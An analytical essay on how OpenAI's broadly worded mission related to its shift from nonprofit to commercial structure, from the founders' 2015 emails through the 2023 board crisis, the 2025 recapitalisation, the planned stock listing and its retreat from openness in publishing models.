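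Musk alleges that OpenAI broke a specific promise, which would be a more serious wrong than keeping the mission vague and would not require any ambiguity. So even if he is right, he was not a victim of a vague mission. He would have been misled by the mission itself only if he took "benefit humanity" to mean that OpenAI would always be a charity, and Altman and Brockman knew this and let him go on believing it.

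OpenAI's defence depends on separating the mission from the structure. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders chose a charity because they believed it "would be the most effective vehicle" for the mission. On this account, they were free to change the structure. But in 2015 Musk and Altman had combined the two by opening their drafts with the word "non-profit" and making freedom from financial obligations part of the goal.

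Brockman also treated the structure as more than a practical arrangement when he wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it they must try their "best to remain a non-profit". Less than three months earlier, he had privately concluded that he wanted the B-corp. He seems to have tailored his message to Musk, though in the same email he told him that investors were much keener than donors and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

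Fortune (2025) reports a former employee's broader allegation, made in a court filing, that OpenAI had used its charter and mission "as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". The emails from 2015 give this little support. If the mission had been a facade from the start, the founders would probably have discussed it more cynically in private, but in emails to Musk, Altman wrote about the good of the world and Brockman about "humanity winning".

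### Could they have been more precise?

The founders may have written a broad mission because they had little idea how AI would develop. Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Less than two years later the founders were discussing a hundred times as much. In February 2016 Sutskever thought large clusters of computers mattered less than good ideas, but by July 2017 he was asking for thousands more processors. That month he also predicted that "robotics should be completely solved" within three years. A detailed plan based on beliefs like these would soon have been out of date.

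Uncertainty about the technology is a good reason not to specify products or dates, but a weaker reason for not saying who would interpret the mission or what would happen to any profits. The founders could have answered those last two questions without knowing how to build AGI, and Altman had already suggested an answer to one of them in June 2015.

The mission probably began as an honest but vague statement by people who had not yet found out how much they disagreed. By September 2017, though, at least one of them had noticed that the mission could survive a change in the organization's structure. When Musk asked what to call the new company, Sutskever suggested keeping the name OpenAI for "continuity of the mission" and said, "It's all the same".

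## Did the broad mission help OpenAI change its structure and commercialise?

OpenAI kept its name and its mission, as Sutskever had suggested. Meanwhile it took on investors, began selling products, planned to end the nonprofit's control, abandoned that plan, issued ordinary shares and prepared for a stock listing. The mission's broad wording made these steps easier to defend, but there is much less evidence that it caused any of them.

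Four questions help to separate the two kinds of influence.

1. Did the mission's text permit something that a narrower text would have forbidden?
2. Did leaders invoke the mission at the time?
3. Did people who objected lack words to cite against the change?
4. Would the change probably have happened anyway?

Answering the first question requires comparing the broad mission with a narrower text. OpenAI wrote one in 2016, when it told the tax authority that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies.

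Broad wording helped to make a change possible if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the last is no. Whatever caused the change, broad wording made it easier to justify if leaders invoked the mission and objectors had little to cite. Suppose a museum chartered to "serve the public" starts charging for entry because its roof leaks. The charter permits the charge and the director can cite it as justification, but it didn't cause the museum to start charging.

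### The capped-profit arm of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its roughly 100 staff into OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. It had decided to expand much faster than it first planned and expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. OpenAI LP capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and TechCrunch reported that some people thought the profits were "limited" in name only. The first round, a little over $100 million, could have returned about $10 billion, the amount OpenAI then thought it would cost to build AGI.

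OpenAI's mission sentence left room for it to change its structure and commercialise because it does not mention investors or legal forms. Its 2016 statements, which described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", would have been harder to reconcile with the new for-profit company. But narrower wording might not have prevented the change, since OpenAI took investors' money while its tax returns still contained that phrase.

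OpenAI's leaders invoked the mission. In 2019, under the heading "The mission comes first", OpenAI wrote that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". This treated the company's structure as something that could change while the mission lasted. Anyone who accepted that distinction would find it awkward to object to a later change merely because it altered the structure.

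Critics had little in the mission to quote in reply. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) asked what the change in structure meant "for the mission intentions it has wildly flung about". That is a fair question, but it isn't an accusation that OpenAI broke a particular promise.

OpenAI would probably have changed its structure even without the broad mission. The founders had been discussing a for-profit company since July 2017, before the present mission sentence appeared in the 2018 Charter, so that wording cannot be why they wanted investors. The new sentence may have made the change easier, and its timing is consistent with that, but no published email shows that they rewrote the mission for this purpose.

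OpenAI also made more specific commitments in 2019. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. In Quinn's terms, the leaders had kept a broad goal and attached firm commitments to it.

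### Microsoft's money and the first product

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI later in 2019, and by October 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's mission statement did not prevent this. OpenAI said the first investment would support building beneficial AGI, which again presented the money as a means to the mission.

The larger change was OpenAI's move into commercial products. In March 2019 it wrote that for the time being it would work only on new AI technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. By 2020 it had built its first product.

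OpenAI (2024) later explained that, to raise more capital, "we needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue before reaching AGI". It added that it had meanwhile begun to deliver the "benefits" part of the mission without waiting for AGI. By this account, OpenAI released the product because investors wanted evidence of revenue, and the mission gave it a more attractive way to describe the same decision. OpenAI wrote this four years afterwards and may have tidied up its reasons, but a company trying to flatter itself would more likely have put the benefits first.

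The description worked because "artificial general intelligence" can include the models that lead up to it. If the mission had promised only to distribute the benefits of AGI once it existed, early products would have been only a way to raise money, which OpenAI would still have needed. An employee who disliked the change could have cited the March 2019 statement, but OpenAI had worded the part about returns as a hope.

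ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Two years later, more than 300 million people were using it each week, most of them for free, and the nonprofit's board was responsible for one of the world's best-known products.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The four were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote, so the four needed nobody else's consent.

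In a short public statement, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example, but it repeated the mission and said it remained committed to it. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would fall apart unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. According to a later open letter from staff, the directors replied that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, testifying in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, remembered Toner saying something to that effect.

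The two sides read the word "ensure" differently. If the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI itself, a board that lets the company collapse has failed completely. Toner read it as requiring a good outcome whoever builds AGI, which might mean closing a company whose leader the board can't trust. OpenAI's own documents supported her reading. The Charter allowed OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping others, and in 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. The directors approached Anthropic about a merger that weekend, without success.

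Most of the staff supported the executives' reading. On 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had already offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The signatories accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Sutskever, who had said he regretted his part in the dismissal, also signed.

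Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board, made up of the software executive Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman wrote that he had acted "in service of keeping this team and its mission together".

The crisis was at least partly about trust, not only about what the mission meant. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, and that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had caused it. Such a breakdown could happen under any mission. The mission's meaning became important after the dismissal, when both sides had to explain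 why their preferred outcome deserved support.

Employees may also have signed the letter for financial reasons. They were about to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Some may have signed simply because nearly everyone else had. It is impossible to tell from the letter how many signatories had thought about the difference between building AGI and ensuring that someone builds it well.

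#### Did the mission unite first and divide later?

Research on vague goals suggests that they unite people early on but divide them once a decision needs a single answer. Parts of the crisis over Altman's leadership fit this pattern well. Whether he would run OpenAI was a yes-or-no question, so nobody could postpone it or satisfy both sides by giving each its own project. Both sides appealed to the mission, and the winners continued to describe their success as loyalty to it.

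The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft controlled much of OpenAI's funding and computing power, and the staff could cripple the company by leaving. An observer could have known all this beforehand. The side with practical power won, and the wording of the mission stayed the same.

Other parts of the strategic ambiguity account fit OpenAI's history badly. The founders had already quarrelled over control in 2017, so there was no long period of unity for the vague mission to explain. In 2023 more than nine in ten staff signed the same letter, rather than dividing into camps with different readings of the mission.

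The crisis is poor evidence for the theory if both a split and near-unanimity would confirm it. A defender could describe the near-unanimity as unified diversity at its most effective, because safety researchers and product managers could sign a letter about "our mission" while meaning different things by it. That may be true, but interviews asking signatories what they thought the mission required would be much better evidence.

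The crisis tested one of the commitments of 2019. Investors had accepted in writing that they might lose their stakes for the sake of the mission. The board's decision to fire Altman put those stakes at risk, and it was reversed after five days. The terms investors had signed left them free to lobby for his return and offer his staff jobs.

### Two plans for the nonprofit

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and hire staff to run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science, but, as Fortune (2024) put it, "would no longer serve a controlling role".

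OpenAI gave its mission as the reason for changing its structure. It argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Investors had reason to want this changed after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

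The post also reinterpreted the mission without changing its wording. OpenAI now described the mission as "a continuous objective", not as the task of building one particular system. In 2019 it had hoped that the capped-profit structure would work "until our mission is complete". A continuous objective is never complete, so there is no point at which the company would finish raising money and turn to distributing the benefits.

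In April 2025, critics of this plan, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. They called their open letter "Not for Private Gain", after a phrase in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The phrase was useful to them because it was part of the legal document that bound the charity and because, unlike "benefits all of humanity", it ruled something out.

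On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In December 2024 OpenAI's leaders had presented the end of nonprofit control as a way to advance the mission. A little over four months later, Altman told staff that nonprofit control "will not change", and justified the new plan with the same mission statement.

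This episode is the closest thing in OpenAI's history to a test of the broad mission's effect. The mission permitted the December plan, and OpenAI's leaders cited the mission in support of it, but the plan failed once officials with power over the charity became involved. Musk's lawsuit may also have made the board cautious. Whether or not it did, the broad mission was not enough for the plan to succeed.

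The investors still got much of what they wanted. In May Altman also announced "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which would remove the cap on investors' profits. He argued that the capped-profit structure had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but not one with many competing companies.

### Who owns and controls OpenAI?

OpenAI carried out the revised plan in October 2025 by recapitalising its for-profit arm, now called OpenAI Group PBC. The arm's owners exchanged their claims on capped profits for ordinary shares.

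| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Special rights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | Appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time; may receive more shares later |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, under a separate contract |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | No power to appoint directors |

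On paper, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has complete control of the board, though it owns only about a quarter of the stock. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the nonprofit had given up 74 per cent of control, but that figure is the share of the company that others own.

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have mostly the same members. At the time of the recapitalisation, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chaired the safety committee and could attend the Group's board meetings but not vote. So if the Foundation's directors considered replacing the Group's directors, they would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In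 September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board.

The Foundation's financial interest in the company has also changed. Under the old structure, it owned whatever profits exceeded the investors' caps. It now holds shares, which were worth about $130 billion in October 2025, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company. It will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require OpenAI Group to be worth more than $5 trillion, even before counting any new shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argued in OpenAI's announcement that the company's success would give the nonprofit more to spend on philanthropy. That is true, but the shares also give the people who must restrain the company a reason to want its share price to rise.

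Much of the pressure to finish the deal came from outside OpenAI, because about $29 billion in funding depended on the restructuring. Gioino reports that $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in 2024 would have turned into debt if the company had not restructured. The Japanese investor SoftBank had also made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

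Microsoft also needed reasons to agree. Besides Microsoft's stake and longer rights to the technology, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, as OpenAI (2025) announced the same day. In return, OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. These terms are better evidence of why the parties signed than any statement about humanity.

The broad mission helped OpenAI present the restructuring. Both the Foundation and the Group could adopt it word for word, so Taylor could say that the nonprofit was "dedicated to that same mission". If the mission had included a sentence about being free from the need for financial return, the Group could hardly have adopted it. The Group would have needed its own mission, which readers could have compared with the Foundation's. But the mission did not decide the terms of the deal, and the attorneys general secured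 concessions before they let it go ahead.

### The stock listing

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it filed its IPO paperwork in June 2026, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). It has not yet listed. In early December 2026, it planned to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

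In September, Altman explained the delay by saying it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public "given everything happening with safety", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure for such moments, because fulfilling the mission might require decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

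A more mundane explanation is financial. Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December OpenAI was struggling to raise money privately. It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, so it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

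Sales had also stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites reports that revenue had stayed at an annual rate of about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20 per cent below the company's own expectations. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, although it reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet. A company in that position might wait for better results before going public, even if it had no safety concerns.

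Altman may have been sincere, since the two explanations are compatible, but outsiders cannot use the mission to choose between them. OpenAI's leaders could have justified listing in 2026 by saying that the money would bring AI to more people, and they could justify postponing by saying that the delay would make AI safer. A delay while investors were eager to buy would be better evidence that safety drove the decision.

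### Does wide use fulfil the mission?

In his letter of May 2025, Altman made a serious argument that commercial growth serves OpenAI's mission. People benefit from AI when they can use it. They already use ChatGPT for work, learning and medical questions, but OpenAI has to limit their use because it cannot meet demand. Supplying everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Donors will not give that much, but investors might if they receive ordinary shares. Altman concluded that a structure which attracts investors is the best way to fulfil the mission, and called the service one of the mission's "most direct" fulfilments.

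The argument's strongest evidence is financial. OpenAI raised about $137 million in cash donations in its early years, less than a thousandth of the cost of the computing it later agreed to buy from Microsoft. The argument also explains why free users matter, since a laboratory that published papers and sold nothing would have given most people no direct benefit.

Critics can accept those facts and still reject the conclusion. Altman equates benefit with use, but people can use a product a lot without being better off. He also assumes that OpenAI must itself supply the world. If "ensure" allows OpenAI to help others or press for better laws instead, OpenAI does not need trillions of dollars. Its need for capital would then result from how it chose to pursue the mission, and would not show that the mission required that choice.

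Investors may also change what a company does after they fund it. Lévesque argues that AI companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", and doubts that any of them has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so costs money. OpenAI can answer that the nonprofit still appoints the directors. But those directors must keep a very expensive business solvent, so the strength of that answer depends on what they do when wide use and revenue conflict.

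PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted its staff to concentrate on increasing short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. This fits awkwardly with the argument that OpenAI had to raise money in order to reach everyone. OpenAI could reply that revenue now will pay for wider use later, and it may be right. But it could give the same reply every year unless it committed to an amount of free access that outsiders could check.

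### Computing, competition and personal interest

Three explanations that don't involve the mission's wording account for most of the changes. The best supported is the cost of computing, which worried the founders two years before they had a for-profit arm. OpenAI's estimates of its computing needs later rose from billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and each large increase preceded a new structure or a new appeal to investors.

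The role of competition is harder to separate from that of computing costs, because rivals' spending is part of the reason OpenAI needed so much computing power. When OpenAI published its December 2024 plan, it linked to reports that Meta's and Anthropic's models were becoming more popular. Competition for customers explains less of the 2019 change, because OpenAI had no products then. Its leaders worried more about being outspent by large companies, especially Google.

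The interests of leaders and investors explain the terms of OpenAI's restructuring better than its direction. Investors got the uncapped returns they wanted, and staff received shares they could sell. Musk's lawyer pressed Brockman to give back $29 billion, which is some indication of what the changes were worth to one founder. But people who expected to become rich could also believe that OpenAI needed the money.

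None of these accounts explains why OpenAI remained one organisation throughout. Its leaders could just as well have responded to a need for $10 billion by abandoning the charity and starting again elsewhere.

### Made possible, or made easier to justify?

| Change | Permitted by the mission but not by a narrower text? | Leaders invoked the mission? | Objectors lacked words? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
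| Capped-profit arm, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| Microsoft's money and first product, 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| Plan to end nonprofit control, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | It failed |
| Recapitalisation, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, in some form |
| Stock listing, planned for 2027 | Yes | Yes, to explain the delay | Unclear | Probably, if investors are willing |

The column on permission is the least informative, because a mission as broad as OpenAI's permits nearly everything, including the plan that failed. The column on what would have happened anyway is the most important but the least certain, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2019 with a different mission. Still, no change that OpenAI completed has both a yes in the first column and a likely no in the last, so the case that broad wording made these changes possible is weak.

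There is a good case that the broad mission made it easier for OpenAI to justify changing its structure and commercialising. Its leaders invoked the mission for every change, sometimes to defend opposite policies, and never had to announce that they were giving it up. Critics had more success when they could quote a legal document or appeal to officials than when they had only the mission statement to cite.

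The mission's broad wording may have helped OpenAI commercialise. But a large commercial AI laboratory with many of the same people would probably exist today even if the founders had written in 2015 that OpenAI would always be a charity and would never sell anything. When they decided in 2017 that they needed billions of dollars, they could have amended that sentence, or left and started a company. Musk had already registered one. In November 2023, more than 700 employees showed that they would consider moving to a new employer within days.

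Without the broad mission, however, the founders might have had to commercialise through a new company. That company would have had to do without the charity's name, its donor-funded research and its reputation for putting humanity before profit, or buy what it could. The broad mission let the founders keep these while they changed the rest of the organisation. Their value is hard to estimate, but Brockman evidently thought it was considerable, since he told Musk that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool".

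## Did the broad mission help OpenAI become less open?

OpenAI's name suggests a commitment to openness that its mission statement leaves out. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further when the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's technology might surpass human intelligence. He said he expected it would, but that it would be open source and "anything the group develops will be available to everyone" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). A little over seven years later, OpenAI declined to disclose the size of its best model.

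### Four meanings of "open"

An AI developer can be open in several ways. It can publish its research, release its code and model weights, offer wide access to its products, or share the benefits with the public. It can share the benefits while keeping its research, code and weights secret.

These aims can conflict. A company that gives away a model's weights can't charge much for access to the model, because anyone with enough computers can run a copy. If the company needs that income to pay for free users, its commitment to wide access becomes a reason to keep the weights to itself. OpenAI's 2015 pledge was about publishing research and code, but the word "open" fits all four.

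### "Totally OK to not share the science"

The blog Slate Star Codex had responded to Altman's promise with an argument about a race between two AI developers. One tests its AI until it is confident the system is safe, and the other doesn't bother. If the careful developer publishes everything it learns, the careless one can copy the work, skip the tests and finish first. This matters less if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, and openness then keeps any one company from gaining too much power. But the careless developer finishing first could be fatal if AI goes from weak to far beyond human ability within weeks, which researchers call a "hard takeoff".

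*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that on 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk the article and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever summarised the danger rather than arguing against it, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everybody should gain from AI once somebody had built it, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that, "for recruitment purposes", sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" for now and perhaps for a while longer. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

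This is the clearest case in OpenAI's records of a word having different public and private meanings. A researcher who had read Altman's interview would have expected OpenAI to release whatever it built. Sutskever's definition required only that everyone benefit from AI, which a company can claim to be achieving while it publishes nothing. His remark in brackets also shows that sharing, and a name that advertised it, helped OpenAI recruit. That February, Brockman reported that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year, several times the founding team's salary. The freedom to publish may have partly made up for OpenAI's lower pay.

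But the email doesn't show a plan to deceive. Sutskever thought sharing was the right policy for the time being, and OpenAI did share, so early recruits could publish. Eleven weeks later, Brockman told a journalist something close to Sutskever's private definition. Answering *Wired* about holding back dangerous technology, he wrote that OpenAI would in all cases give away "all the benefits of all of our research".

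Altman's promise is harder to defend than Sutskever's email. Less than six months before he told Levy that everything would be available to everyone, Altman wrote to Musk about an "ongoing conversation" over what OpenAI should and shouldn't open-source.

Musk has used both meanings. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he said OpenAI "was created as an open source" organisation and that he had named it for that reason. In his lawsuit, he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing the email and his reply, "Yup". It replaced Sutskever's mention of recruitment with an ellipsis in the main text of its post, but VentureBeat quoted the whole sentence.

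The email only partly supports OpenAI's case. Musk agreed that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it approached a dangerous technology, but not that it could do so to stay ahead of competitors, so it matters why OpenAI became less open.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's attitude to publishing had changed by January 2018, when Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing". He was explaining why a count of conference papers was a poor measure of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI could still publish code and blog posts. In its Charter, released that April, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

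| Model | What OpenAI published about it | Weights | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | A detailed paper | Released in stages | Anyone who downloaded it |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A detailed paper, including the model's size | Withheld | Developers whom OpenAI approved |
| GPT-4 (2023) | A 98-page report without the model's size, training data or training method | Withheld | Subscribers and approved developers |
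| gpt-oss (2025) | The design, but not the training data | Released | Anyone who downloaded it |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Prices, technical limits and findings about its hacking ability | Withheld | Business customers in a trusted-access programme |

GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so OpenAI released only a small version in February 2019. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

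OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. It sold access through an interface that ran the model on computers it controlled, and in September 2020 it licensed the model to Microsoft. It had mentioned licensing as a possible source of income eighteen months earlier, in its draft announcement of the for-profit arm, and a plan to license models gave it another reason to stop giving them away.

With GPT-4, OpenAI also stopped publishing much of the science. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4, according to a Verge article quoted on downes.ca. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, joked on Twitter that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI".

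OpenAI released model weights again in August 2025, for two models called gpt-oss. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) calls them open source in its title, which shows that even this technical term is used loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for the term, also requires developers to explain what data they used. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this explanation.

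In 2026 OpenAI has published a good deal about what its models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, with the right tools, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI launched the model for some business customers. 吴 (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that OpenAI planned to admit subscribers within days but kept tighter limits on advanced hacking abilities. By October, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 was rolling out in ChatGPT worldwide.

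OpenAI has been less forthcoming about how it makes these models. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained the two cheaper models "with similar methods" to Astra's, which would tell a rival very little. It adds that they "help distribute the benefits of that intelligence". In 2016 Sutskever had contrasted sharing the benefits with sharing the science, and a decade later OpenAI could use much the same idea to describe a cheaper product. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, likewise gave OpenAI's goal as putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which OpenAI can do without explaining how the AI works.

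### Safety or competition?

If safety explains the change, OpenAI would have withheld more as its models became more dangerous and shared more when a fear proved unfounded. A competitive motive would instead have led it to withhold whatever would help its rivals, even if it was harmless, and sell access to the rest.

The release of GPT-2 fits the safety explanation. OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, and it released the full model after the misuse it feared did not appear. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but it could still have been sincere. He also says the episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing more capable models step by step so that society can adapt.

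Safety also accounts for many of the restrictions in 2026. Astra's hacking ability gives OpenAI an obvious reason to be careful about who uses it. Others share this concern. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became public that July only after a review by the Trump administration. But this kind of danger is mainly a reason to restrict what customers can do with a model. It is a weaker reason to hide how many chips the company used to train it, since knowing that number wouldn't help anyone use the model for hacking.

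OpenAI could reply with Slate Star Codex's argument that such details help other developers catch up, including careless ones. Those careless developers are also competitors, so hiding research from them would serve both safety and profit, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from the month after GPT-4's release, an interviewer asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had become less open for safety reasons or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that the models' capability was "still not that high" and that AI was "in the competitive phase". He predicted that safety would one day become the "obvious and immediate driver".

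This is strong evidence for competition, because Sutskever's answer did not help OpenAI's case. He believed that releasing very powerful models would be irresponsible, and he could easily have said that GPT-4 was already one of them. His answer also weakens OpenAI's use of Musk's "Yup", since he said that the danger that had justified secrecy in 2016 had not yet arrived. OpenAI can still point out that Sutskever had said only that it should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, and that it was closer in 2023 than in 2016.

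Concern about rivals went back to at least January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk about doing research in the open without the means to compete. He wrote that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman the next day.

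Competition can also make a company more open. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different AI models, had downloadable weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. A company whose rivals give models away may attract developers by doing the same, so OpenAI's release of gpt-oss does not necessarily mean it had returned to its ideals of 2015. An explanation that can account for both secrecy and openness deserves some suspicion, but for 2016 and 2023 this one is based on what Sutskever said at the time.

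### What the loose wording did

The Charter is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI used the word "open" to conceal its plans. In April 2018, ten months before it held back GPT-2, OpenAI announced in the Charter that it would publish less. Anyone who joined or invested in the company after that could have read the warning, and OpenAI is unlikely to have published it if it depended on people misunderstanding its name.

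However, the warning was incomplete because OpenAI gave safety and security as its reasons but not competition, which Karpathy had raised two months before Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter. The emails don't show that anyone left competition out on purpose. Still, readers of the Charter would have expected OpenAI to become more secretive as the danger grew, but in 2023 it became more secretive while Sutskever thought the danger was still modest.

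Eisenberg's point that vague language spares leaders from admitting a reversal is also a poor fit for OpenAI's behaviour in 2023, because Sutskever admitted one. When The Verge asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong", as quoted by timboucher.ca. A year later, OpenAI said its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI and that Musk had always understood this. That is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's admission, because OpenAI would have had little to be wrong about if "open" had only ever meant shared benefits.

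The broad mission probably did very little to make OpenAI less open. Its best-known sentence doesn't mention research, so OpenAI could withhold GPT-4's details without rewording it. But OpenAI's more specific promise to share its plans and capabilities didn't prevent the change either. OpenAI dropped that promise from the tax return it signed in November 2019, the same month it released the full GPT-2, and before it had permanently withheld a major language model.

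The vagueness of "open" was more useful, mainly for explaining the change afterwards. It allowed OpenAI to keep its name and to argue in 2024 that free access to ChatGPT was what the name had meant. This reduced the embarrassment, but the name had caused it in the first place. A laboratory with a neutral name would not have needed the argument, and Schmidt could not have joked about the name.

The double meaning may have been most valuable much earlier, when OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies that could pay several times as much. Sutskever evidently thought that sharing everything helped OpenAI recruit. Whether the double meaning also helped depends on whether those researchers would still have joined if they had seen his email before accepting their offers. Some might have, since he expected OpenAI to keep sharing for some time.

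## Do other AI developers show the same pattern?

OpenAI's history alone cannot show whether a broad mission helps a company become more commercial, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done with a narrower one. Comparing it with its rivals partly addresses this problem. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have missions about as broad as OpenAI's but different legal forms. Meta and xAI have built similar models under missions that don't promise to benefit humanity.

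### What a comparison can show

Suppose three restaurants all promise "good food for everyone". One is a charity, one is a cooperative and one belongs to a chain. When rents in the street double, all three raise their prices. Their customers can conclude that being a charity or a cooperative didn't prevent the increase. They can't tell whether the promise made any difference, because all three restaurants made the same one. To find out, they would need a fourth restaurant that paid the same rent but had promised never to charge more than $10 for a meal.

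No frontier AI developer has a precisely worded mission to compare with the ambiguous ones. Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is therefore a reasonable test of whether legal form matters, but a poor test of whether wording does.

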